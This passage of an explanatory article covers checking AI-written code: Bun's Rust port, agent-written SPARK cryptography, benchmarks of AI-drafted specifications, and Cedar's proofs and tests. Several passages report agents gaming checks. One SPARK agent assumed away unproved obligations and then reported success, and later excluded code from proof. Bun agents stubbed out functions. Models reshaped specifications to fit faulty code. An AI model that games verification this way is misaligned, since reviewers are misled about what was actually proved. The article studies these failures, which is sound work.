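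Who writes the code from now on may matter more. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits from Bun's bot in one month, compared with 790 from Sumner, and more than 5,000 open pull requests. Developers who knew the Zig version could navigate the Rust code on the day it was merged, but that knowledge will go out of date if bots write most of the changes and few people read them.

### Where light checks on each step are enough

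During the port, a bad edit did very little harm because it sat on a branch that no customer used and that Sumner could have discarded. In the cost rule, *L* for a single edit was usually just the work of repairing it later, so it wouldn't have been worth having a person approve each one. *L* was this low only because heavy gates came later, first the full suite and then three months of checks and trials. If the team had released each edit as agents finished it, *L* would have been much higher.

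Orosz thinks a team needs three things to repeat this: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Bun also had a complete older version to copy and tests that didn't need translating. The compiler caught many errors without anyone having to write tests for them, and Anthropic could try the result in a product of its own.

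These conditions may matter more than the choice of model. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* used a similar loop on a 12,500-line C program and found that the model used made no material difference, because compiler errors and failed runs guided the revisions. Qwen3.6-27B needed the fewest rounds, though it is far smaller than the leading models. But the C program was about a fortieth the size of Bun, and weaker models might struggle with something larger.

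A new product, like a new feature, lacks an older version and existing tests. Paul Dix, in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, thinks people make too much of this. He argues that AI can refine a very complex program until it works if someone builds a way to verify it. He may be right, but building that for a new product means deciding what the program should do in thousands of cases. Bun's developers had made such decisions over five years.

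An old system with few tests is in a better position, because a team can record what the system does and use the recordings as tests. An agent that acts on live data can't work this way, because discarding a branch doesn't restore a deleted database. Security software is also a poor fit if tests are the main check, because attackers will look for inputs that the tests left out.

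## Security software that AI agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK

A proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out, which makes it attractive for security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote about 76,000 lines of security software in SPARK and checked it with a proof tool called GNATprove. SPARK is a subset of the Ada language that leaves out features such tools can't analyse. Philipp works at secunet, a German security company, so this is an insider's account, but the code and proofs are public.

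The collection includes encryption and hashing routines and the protocols behind secure web connections (TLS 1.3), VPNs (IKEv2) and remote logins (SSH). It also has a certificate authority and a messaging client that runs without an ordinary operating system. GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. People wrote the code and specification for a hash map that accounts for 5,039 of them, so the agents' own total is 44,241.

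### What a proof obligation is

A proof obligation is a single logical statement that has to be true for a program to be safe or correct. Suppose a program builds a 33-byte packet from a one-byte label and a 32-byte key:

```ada
for I in 1 .. 32 loop
   Packet (I + 1) := Key (I);
end loop;
```

GNATprove generates an obligation to prove that the write's index, I + 1, lies between 1 and 33 for every I from 1 to 32. It generates others for reading the key and for the addition, all of them true, and passes them to automatic solvers. If the packet were only 32 bytes long, the first obligation would be false at I = 32, and GNATprove would report the line, often with a counterexample. Harder code needs hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, and people doing proofs by hand spend much of their effort writing them.

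If the agent writes `Key (33 - I)` instead of `Key (I)`, the loop copies the key backwards. The index still stays between 1 and 32, so every obligation remains true and the loop is provably free of run-time errors. To catch this mistake, someone has to add a postcondition, a statement of what must hold when the code finishes. In this case, each `Packet (I + 1)` must equal `Key (I)`. GNATprove then generates an obligation for the postcondition and fails to prove it.

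SPARK proofs come in three strengths. The weakest shows that the program gives every variable a value before using it and that data flows only where the programmer declared. A proof of absence of run-time errors also rules out overflows and reads or writes outside an array. This is valuable in itself because attackers often exploit such faults. The strongest, a proof of functional correctness, shows that the program computes what its specification requires.

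Proving functional correctness requires a formal description of the right answer. X25519, a method for two parties to agree on a key, does arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. These numbers are too large for a processor to handle at once, so fast code splits them up. For the proof, the agent wrote a ghost model, a plain mathematical version of the arithmetic that never runs in the finished program. GNATprove showed that the fast code always gives the same results as this model.

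### Which modules reached which level

The table gives the strongest proof for each module and the main checks outside the proof. Test vectors are published inputs with their correct outputs.

| Module | What GNATprove proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing | Right function | Test vectors |
| AES encryption | Right function | Test vectors, timing tools |
| X25519 key agreement | Right function | Test vectors, timing tools |
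| ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, quantum-resistant key agreement | No run-time errors | Test vectors, timing tools |
| ML-DSA, XMSS and LMS, quantum-resistant signatures | No run-time errors; for LMS, also that a new key's first signature verifies | Test vectors; reference programs for XMSS and LMS |
| TLS 1.3 and messaging client | No run-time errors | Test vectors, connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |
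| IKEv2 | No run-time errors | Connections to strongSwan |
| SSH | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSH |
| Certificate authority | Right function for parsing, no run-time errors for signing | Unit tests, use through TLS |
| Hash map written by people | Right function | Unit tests |

The agents proved functional correctness where the mathematics was simple enough to model. For every protocol and quantum-resistant scheme, they proved little more than the absence of run-time errors. None of the proofs shows that a protocol is secure, and Philipp describes the SSH, IKEv2 and messaging code as prototypes.

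The number of obligations is a poor guide to how much behaviour the proofs cover. The hash map has about 2,800 obligations per thousand lines and the SSH code has about 310, probably largely because the hash map has a full functional specification. GNATprove discharged all the obligations in both.

### Two defects that the proofs missed

The first defect was in FrodoKEM's encoder, which spreads a secret message over a grid of 64 numbers. FrodoKEM's smallest parameter set uses a 128-bit message, so each number carries two bits. The larger sets use 192-bit and 256-bit messages, which need three and four bits per number. The agent's encoder always used two, so it had no room for a third of the 192-bit message or half of the 256-bit one.

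GNATprove discharged every proof obligation because encoding too few bits causes no overflow or out-of-bounds array access. The code also passed the official test vectors for the smallest parameter set, and only the vectors for the larger sets exposed the mistake. FrodoKEM had been proved only to be free of run-time errors. It therefore seems more accurate to say that nobody had formally specified what the encoder should produce than to call this a correct proof of a wrong specification, as Philipp does.

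In the SSH code, the mistake was in how the two sides derive their encryption keys after the handshake. Each side hashes a shared secret *K*, a hash *H* of the handshake, a letter *X* for the particular key, and a session identifier. The standard and the agent's code used these orders:

- Standard: *K*, *H*, *X*, session identifier
- Agent: *K*, *X*, *H*, session identifier

GNATprove again proved every check. The handshake with OpenSSH, an independent and widely used SSH program, appeared to work because the key exchange and the server's signature depend on *H*, not on the derived keys. Then the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt. Two copies of the agent's program could have communicated without errors, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

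A postcondition could have specified the correct field order, but an agent that misread the standard could repeat its mistake in the postcondition, as in the gift-card task, and the proof would succeed. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications. With such a specification, the transposed fields would have left an obligation unproved.

Both defects made the software incompatible with other programs, a kind of mistake that test vectors and independent peers are good at catching. Many security holes cause no incompatibility. A TLS client that never checks whether a certificate has expired still connects to every honest server, and GNATprove won't detect the missing check unless someone specifies it. Philipp doesn't report an outside security audit, so the software may still contain holes like this. One proposed addition is Tamarin, a tool that checks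 whether a protocol's logic keeps secrets and authenticates the parties.

### Timing leaks

A program can compute the right function and still reveal a secret by how long it takes. Suppose a server compares a 16-byte code with the correct one, byte by byte, and stops at the first mismatch. It accepts only the right code, so a functional proof succeeds. But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure that difference can work out the code one byte at a time, needing at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 256¹⁶.

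Philipp dealt with this by adding two timing tools to the agent's loop as a pass/fail gate. TIMECOP checks for branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data, while dudect times many runs and checks for statistical differences. Both can miss leaks in code that a test run doesn't execute. Philipp lists timing checks for AES, the key-agreement schemes ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and the X25519 family, but none for ML-DSA, which also handles secret keys.

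### When the agent weakened the question

The agents started from a plain description or a published standard. They wrote tests, specifications and code, ran GNATprove, and repaired whatever it couldn't prove. The automatic solvers couldn't prove a few of the obligations, so the agents wrote proofs for those in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step. A human supervisor gave general direction and chose between options, but wrote no code, specifications or proofs. Partway through, the project switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, with no noticeable change in quality.

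In its first version of ML-KEM, the agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it told the prover to assume the missing facts instead of fixing the code, then reported success. A person found this during review. After Philipp added a rule against it to the agent's instructions, the agent stopped making such assumptions. But it later excluded code from the proof in many places, which also leaves the prover with no failures to report. Agents in the Bun port did much the same when they replaced functions with stubs to get the code to compile.

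Code that uses network sockets or the operating system's random numbers has to stay outside SPARK, so a project can't ban exclusions outright. Someone has to decide whether each exclusion is legitimate, and Philipp relies on written instructions and human review for this. A script could at least list every new assumption and exclusion, so a reviewer doesn't have to find them among thousands of lines.

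The agent also wrote many of the tests, and Philipp didn't separately audit them. They could contain the same misreadings as the code, which made the official test vectors and the connections to independent programs especially important.

### What the proofs cost

ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp claims that proof with agents takes 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable proof by hand. The claim comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable implementation and proof, whereas the agent needed about six hours of supervision. That gives a ratio of 40, which Philipp halves to 20 to allow for reviewing the work and building the agent's instructions.

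The paper's abstract applies this range to the whole collection, although its main text describes the comparison as only illustrative. One developer's time on one module is weak evidence of the average, and a more experienced developer might have been much faster. The comparison also covers only proving that the code has no run-time errors. According to Philipp, the leading verified cryptography libraries took dedicated teams several years. Nobody has measured how long an agent would take to prove that FrodoKEM computes the right function.

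The agent also copied FrodoKEM's logic for each parameter set instead of writing it once, and some of its comments didn't match the code. Both problems may make future changes harder to review.

The saving could be much smaller than claimed and still be large. At an invented rate of €100 an hour, six hours of work cost €600 and six weeks cost €24,000. In the cost rule, this lower *c* justifies proofs for code where a defect would do far less damage. But the catch rate *d* covers only run-time errors here, so the proofs would still have missed the encoder and key-derivation defects.

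### Can AI write the specification?

If agents can write code and proofs this cheaply, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the work. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write the specification too. Agents were asked to turn the descriptions of 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces into specifications for Verus, a proof tool for Rust. Each specification needed a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the right outputs for each input.

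Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number isn't there. There are four ways to get the specification wrong:

| Mistake | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition accepts invalid inputs | Allows the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | Correct code may be impossible to prove |
| Precondition rejects valid inputs | Forbids repeats, as in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Code can pass and still fail on those inputs |
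| Postcondition accepts wrong outputs | Allows position 3 for the number 20, though 20 first occurs at position 1 | Wrong code can pass |
| Postcondition rejects right outputs | Never allows −1 | Correct code cannot pass |

The most dangerous mistakes are overly strict preconditions and overly weak postconditions, because the proof can still succeed and nobody has a reason to look further.

Agarwal and colleagues checked for all four. Verus specifications normally can't run, so the researchers extended a feature that compiles them into ordinary code, then ran each specification on an average of about 230 tests. Many tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had written to break each other's solutions. Agents saw only three sample tests, all examples that a specification should accept. A specification counted as correct only if it passed every test.

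Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, often because their specifications didn't compile. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only whether specifications accepted what they should. So about 19% of its specifications passed all of those tests but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output.

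Many of these failures were on problems the model could solve. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 problems where it got the specification wrong and Agarwal and colleagues had code-writing results. Unlike a program, which only has to produce a right answer, a specification also has to rule out every wrong one.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 problems in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt 57.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for code. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt 29.8% of the time. With four attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one acceptable specification for 81.3% of problems. The problems and rules differ from those in Verus-SpecGym, so these figures don't show whether models have improved.

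Training on synthetic examples and on rewards from tests and AI judges raised a 27-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate from 4.5% to 65.7%. But a specification that passes those checks can still be wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications from their trained models and confirmed that 90 were correct. All the errors were in the part that defines valid inputs. If the same share holds throughout, the 27-billion-parameter model's true success rate is about 59%.

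Errors got through several layers of checks in the researchers' own dataset of 3,037 problems. Each problem has two postconditions, one for proofs and one that can run on tests. Attempts to prove them equivalent exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed both the tests and the AI judges. Manual review then found errors in 21 of the 300 problems set aside for evaluation. In nine cases, both postconditions contained the same misunderstanding, so proving them equivalent could not reveal it.

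### Specifications written with the code in view

An agent may write the specification while looking at code that is already wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them faulty. Given a description and a program, models had to write a specification without knowing whether the program was correct. If the program is faulty, a good specification should make the proof fail.

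One problem is to compute the number of cells in a diamond shape that grows with each step. Given only a correct program, GPT-5.5 copied the program's formula, 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. Given the problem description as well, it defined the number step by step, and the solvers couldn't prove that this matched the formula. The copied specification was easier to prove because it repeated the code, so a wrong formula would have been just as easy to prove.

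With each of the three models tested, only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs got a specification that was valid, matched the description and made the proof fail. With GPT-5.5, 33 faulty programs passed, and with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, 83 did. The specifications for these programs more often described the faulty behaviour than were too weak to detect it.

These results also give a rough idea of how likely a program is to be correct if its proof succeeds. With GPT-5.5, 25.2% of the correct programs passed, compared with 3.7% of the faulty ones. If half of all programs were correct, about 87% of those that passed would be correct. With GPT-5.4-mini, where 14.6% of correct programs and 9.2% of faulty ones passed, the figure would be only 61%. The models ran without extended reasoning, so current agents may well do better.

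When models could revise their specifications after seeing the proof results, the average share of faulty programs with a good specification rose from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse. The researchers suggest that a failed proof can lead a model to change the specification to match the faulty code. A light loop that runs until the proof succeeds encourages such changes.

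### Checking whether a specification matches the request

One way to check a specification is to translate it back into English and compare the translation with the original request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate and a second to compare. The first model isn't given the request, so it can't simply repeat it. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removed the last. The translation was "all elements except the last one", and the second model flagged the mismatch.

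Amster and colleagues tested the method on 362 specifications in the verification language Dafny. Half contained a planted mismatch with the request but still passed Dafny's verifier. The method flagged 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the sound specifications, an average of 93.1%. A single model that saw the request and the specification together averaged 84.0%, or 88.9% when it also got the same hints about what to look for. With a stronger model as the judge, the extra step made little difference.

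Planted defects in short specifications may be easier to find than a model's own mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong. The English translation could still help someone who doesn't read Dafny, though Amster and colleagues didn't test it with human reviewers.

Automatic scores can also leave part of the specification unchecked. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a specification that accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one in its tests, but whose precondition accepted none of the required inputs. A proof against it would not show how the program behaves on those inputs. The team didn't measure how often models make this mistake. The errors that reviewers found in the AUXSPEC sample suggest that preconditions deserve more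 attention than they get.

Even the reference specifications in benchmarks contain errors. Nair and colleagues found one in a specification for the area of a triangle. It should have required the area to be 0 if the base is 0, and twice the area divided by the base to equal the height otherwise. Because of how the conditions were grouped, both requirements applied only when the base was 0, so a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3 could have an area of 999. Lean accepted the definition as well formed.

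### The work left for people

AI can draft useful specifications, but it makes too many errors for people to skip reviewing the important ones. Suppose a module needs 20 specifications, and each has a 90% chance of being right after automatic checks, as in the AUXSPEC review. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Specifications for real protocols could be harder to get right than those for contest problems.

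Reviewers need to compare the specification with the standard or the original request and look for missing requirements. Reading formulas is a poor way to do this. As with TiCoder, a concrete case is easier to judge, such as whether the specification allows a triangle with an area of 999.

People also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. For published standards, they can get it with little effort from test vectors and independent programs, as long as the tests cover every parameter set. Philipp also suggests having several agents work separately from the same standard and comparing their results. This would catch some misreadings, though Ron and colleagues found that separate agents often make the same mistake. A company's own business rules have no official test vectors, so someone who knows the rules has to work out the expected answers.

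## Bugs in formally verified software, and Cedar's pairing of proofs with tests

The defects in Philipp's FrodoKEM and SSH code involved requirements that no proof covered. Researchers who have searched other verified software for bugs similarly report very few in the proved code. Most were in the surrounding code, the verification tools or the specification. The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, prove properties of a small model of their software and then test the production code against that model.

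### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that have to stay consistent, for example by applying customers' requests in the same order, even when one server crashes or the network loses a message. The protocols that keep the servers consistent are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found no protocol bugs, but they found 16 other bugs.

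| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice |

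One of the 11 shim-layer bugs crashed code that Verdi's tools had generated from the proved program. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that lists the missing requests called itself once for each of them and ran out of stack space. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

The build tool's bug was worse, because it could make any proof worthless. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that gives the number of errors. If the prover crashed, the crash message came after that line, so the tool missed it and built the program anyway, even if the program asserted something false. IronFleet's download included incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Any team can guard against this by regularly checking that its tools reject a program that should fail verification.

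Fonseca and colleagues exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification by breaking the program on purpose, which is mutation testing applied to a specification instead of a test suite. IronFleet's servers recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, so a bank transfer isn't made twice if the network delivers the request twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee.

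Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs. These systems are mostly larger than the three research prototypes and have far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. But eight months without finding a protocol bug in the prototypes is good evidence that the proofs worked. A mistake in proved code can survive only if the specification or the tools have a flaw that lets it through.

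Those 12 were only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. Another 230 were in the code that stores data on each server, and 160 were in management tools. Protocol bugs may do more damage than most, but a team that proves only its protocol would probably still have to fix nearly as many bugs as before.

### How CompCert withstood random testing

Almost every proof about source code assumes that the compiler is correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. It used differential testing, which compares the results from different compilers on the same program. If one compiler's result disagreed with the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

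This works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a program may do anything. It lists 52 more where the compiler may choose between results. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from having to avoid or neutralise all of these.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program. CompCert's first six wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. One affected this function:

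```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0 because CompCert got the signs wrong in the comparison. CompCert's main developer later extended the proved part of the compiler to cover such conversions.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction takes a 16-bit number no lower than −32,768, but the description set no limit and the compiler produced −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but not for the real one. In this case the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

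Yang and colleagues then tested the development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding a case where it generated wrong code. In every other compiler, they found bugs in the middle stages, where optimisation takes place and Csmith concentrates its tests. This is a very good comparison of proved and unproved code because the same tool tested both. However, it covers only part of the C language, since Csmith's programs at the time contained no strings, floating-point numbers or dynamically allocated memory.

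The study's results are also encouraging for differential testing. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, whereas the programs written by Knight and Leveson's programmers, and by the AI agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment, often failed on the same inputs. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because compilers differ greatly in their internal design, where most of the bugs are. So two implementations probably make a better test of each other if they work in different ways.

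### lean-zip and the foundations of Lean

lean-zip is a library for compressing files, written largely by AI and proved in Lean. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), a set of slides, the Lean developer Kim Morrison worked on it with Claude Code from February to April 2026, in about 660 sessions that led to about 653 merged pull requests.

lean-zip's main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker would send a file made some other way. Other proofs in the library cover parts of the compression format itself.

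The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in lean-zip. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to keep the AI agent testing the code from learning that it was verified and giving up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and found two bugs.

The first bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about that code. An archive's header lists the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program.

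The second bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. Proofs about Lean programs assume this code is correct. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, computing the sum in 64 bits. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads the file into a space of 23 bytes and can overwrite adjacent memory. Every version of Lean 4 until then had this bug.

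The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This result, which the blog post treats as the remarkable one, is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because Lean normally prevents such errors in any program, proved or not. Even the unproved archive reader had none of its own. The tools also seem to have checked only for crashes and memory errors, so they wouldn't have detected a file that decompressed to the wrong contents.

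A more basic part of Lean failed in July: the kernel, the small program that checks every step of every proof. Openwall (2026), a security notice, reports that someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and that both the kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Three days later, another user traced the result to a bug in the kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independent checkers, but a second checker helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake.

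Someone who writes a proof in good faith is unlikely to run into this kind of bug. The notice is mainly about proofs from untrusted code. Proofs from an AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts one may belong in that category too. Without being asked, Philipp's agent found ways to stop the prover from reporting failures.

### One Cedar rule, from proof to production

An application that uses Cedar keeps its access rules in separate policies. When a user tries to do something, the application sends a request to Cedar's engine, which decides whether to allow it. The engine should allow a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

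TinyTodo, the developers' example, is an app for shared task lists. One policy lets people do anything with lists they own, another lets a list's readers and editors view it, and a third forbids interns from creating lists. Suppose Bob asks to see Alice's list, which she hasn't shared with him. None of the three policies applies, so the engine should refuse. Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* gives an example of an engine that gets this wrong. In simplified form:

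```text
Faulty:   if any forbid policy applies, deny
          otherwise, allow

Correct:  if no forbid policy applies and some permit policy applies, allow
          otherwise, deny
```

The faulty engine lets Bob in. It looks reasonable, and it passes any test in which a policy applies to the request.

To rule out this mistake, the developers state the property that some permit policy applies whenever the answer is "allow". This can't be proved for the faulty engine, because an "allow" from that engine implies only that no forbid policy applies. The correct engine answers "allow" only if a permit policy applies, so the property follows immediately. The proof holds for every set of policies and every request, including ones nobody has thought of. The developers have also proved that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, and that the order of the policies makes no difference.

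These proofs are about a model of the engine, which the team first wrote in Dafny and later in Lean. Customers run a separate program in Rust, which is faster to develop in and gives more helpful error messages. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why the team didn't ship the Lean version. Few programmers know Lean, and engineers would have had to debug the C code it generates. The team also considered proving the Rust code directly but judged that the tools weren't ready.

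Differential testing compares the Rust program with the model. Every day, software generates millions of policies, sets of data and requests, and sends them to both. If a programmer had made the faulty engine's mistake in Rust, the two would disagree on the first request that no policy covered. As in the port of Bun, a second implementation provides the expected answers, but here proofs establish properties of that implementation.

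Neither method checks whether TinyTodo's developers wrote the policies they intended. If they leave out the rule about interns, Cedar will correctly apply the remaining two. A misspelling in a forbid policy is harder to notice. If a forbid policy refers to `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner`, evaluating it causes an error, and Cedar ignores policies that cause errors, so the policy never forbids anything. The theorem that forbid policies always override permit policies is still true, because it covers only policies that apply.

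Cedar has a validator to catch such misspellings before a policy takes effect. It compares each policy with a schema, the application's list of the kinds of data it uses. The team's longest proof shows that a policy the validator accepts will never cause this kind of error, as long as requests follow the schema too.

### What each method found and missed

Disselkoen and colleagues list 25 bugs that their methods found.

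| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and proofs | Design of the validator | 4 |
| Comparing Rust with the model | Deciding requests | 6 |
| Comparing Rust with the model | Validating policies | 4 |
| Testing general properties | Reading and formatting policies | 8 |
| Testing general properties | Whether accepted policies can cause type errors | 3 |

Testing found 21 bugs, ten of them through comparisons with the model. The other 11 came from checks that need no model, such as printing a policy as text, reading it back and checking that nothing has changed. The team used this method for the parser, which it hadn't modelled. It also used random tests to look for errors in accepted policies before it had finished the proof that there are none. Testing first makes sense because a random test could show that a claim is false before anyone spends days trying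 to prove it.

When the model and the Rust code disagree, either one may be wrong. In one case, the model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. Another disagreement exposed a poor design. The model and the Rust code measured the length of a text differently, and there are at least three reasonable ways to measure it. A flag emoji, for instance, is one symbol to a reader but two Unicode characters and eight bytes. The team dropped the feature before release because it would have confused users too.

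Proof and testing also caught different kinds of mistakes. Lean accepts a recursive function only if there is a proof that it always finishes. While writing that proof for Cedar's validator, the team discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed this because such inputs are extremely rare.

The paper describes nine bugs that the generated tests missed. In the most worrying one, the Rust code incorrectly implemented `in`, the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. A proof that forbid policies override permit policies doesn't help if the production engine puts someone in the wrong group. The test generator never produced an input that revealed this mistake. The generator also produced only well-formed policies, so it couldn't find bugs in how Cedar handles malformed ones.

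These gaps explain why the number of tests is a poor measure of how much they show. Amazon Science reports about 100 million tests a night. The 3/*n* rule would put the disagreement rate at no more than about three per 100 million generated inputs if the tests were independent random samples, but they aren't, because the fuzzer steers towards code it hasn't run yet. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", which tests very little. The team added another generator that reduced this to 9.7%.

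### Effort, running time and the release rule

The Lean model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, building the model and proofs took six months, including 18 person-days for the long proof about the validator. The team had already proved the same property in Dafny, so a team starting from nothing would probably need longer.

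Once the proofs are written, Lean takes 185 seconds to check them all and compile the model. An average test takes about 5 microseconds in the model and 7 in Rust. Each of the eight sets of tests runs for six hours a day on four virtual processors. That totals 192 processor-hours a day, which costs less than $10 at an assumed five cents per processor-hour. The team has no particular reason for choosing six hours, except that the tests are reaching little new code by then.

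Amazon doesn't release a new version of Cedar unless the model, the proofs and the differential tests are up to date. Without this rule, developers could add a feature in Rust and put off updating the model, and the proofs would gradually fall behind the product. The rule slows the release of every new feature in the modelled parts. Developers still get quick feedback, because the team saves useful inputs from the fuzzer and runs them as ordinary tests on each change. Those saved inputs caught several mistakes in new features before the code reached the nightly tests.

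### Why authorisation code justifies the cost

In the cost rule, *L* is unusually high for an authorisation engine because a single bug can expose data in every application that uses the engine. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports about 1.17 million downloads. Monitoring helps little because a wrongly allowed request looks like any other, and reverting the code doesn't undo a leak.

Suppose four people spent the full six months on the model and proofs, at $1,000 per working day each, or about $500,000 in total. If a serious bug in the engine would cost its users a total of $10 million, the work pays for itself if it makes such a bug five percentage points less likely. The team size and both dollar figures are invented, but the conclusion would hold even if they were fairly far off. For an internal dashboard, where the worst bug might cost a few thousand dollars, the same work could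 never pay for itself.

Verifying the engine also takes less work than verifying most software would, because its central rule fits in a sentence and seldom changes. A shop's pricing rules, for example, are longer, change every season and may contradict each other.

Amazon uses lighter methods where full proof would take too much effort. According to Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning*, traditional verification can take up to ten times as much effort as building the system. For ShardStore, part of Amazon's S3 storage service, engineers instead wrote specifications that added about 14% to the code, and their methods found 16 bugs. For the engine that controls access to AWS itself, Amazon went further than it did with Cedar. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how the company built a new version in Dafny, translated it into readable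 Java and compared its behaviour with 10¹⁵ production samples before deploying it.

Cedar now also restricts what AI agents can do. AWS explains that a gateway in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service checks an agent's action against Cedar policies before the action runs. A policy that forbids deleting live environments would stop an agent like Kiro from deleting one, regardless of the agent's reasoning. This works only if someone has written the policy and the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

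### Security holes in the code around Cedar

Three security flaws disclosed in 2026 were in software that connects other programs to Cedar's engine. Two were in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the engine. In one, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-55772*, the engine could mistake a plain record of data for an entity, Cedar's term for things such as users and resources. In the other, CedarJava inserted text into Cedar expressions without escaping special characters, so an attacker could add their own policy code. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) rates it 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Fonseca and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in Verdi's shim layer, where a client could hide a second command inside the text of the first.

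The third flaw was in a package that connects Cedar to websites built with Express, a popular JavaScript framework, by translating each web request into a Cedar action. OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) gives the flaw the same severity rating and describes how an attacker could bypass authorisation by changing the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. Even a correct engine can't prevent a bypass if it is given the wrong action to check.

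So a team that uses Cedar should test its own connection to the engine at least as carefully as Cedar's developers test the engine. It could start by testing the complete application with requests that the policies forbid, using odd characters and unusual query strings.

### AI-written policies and proofs

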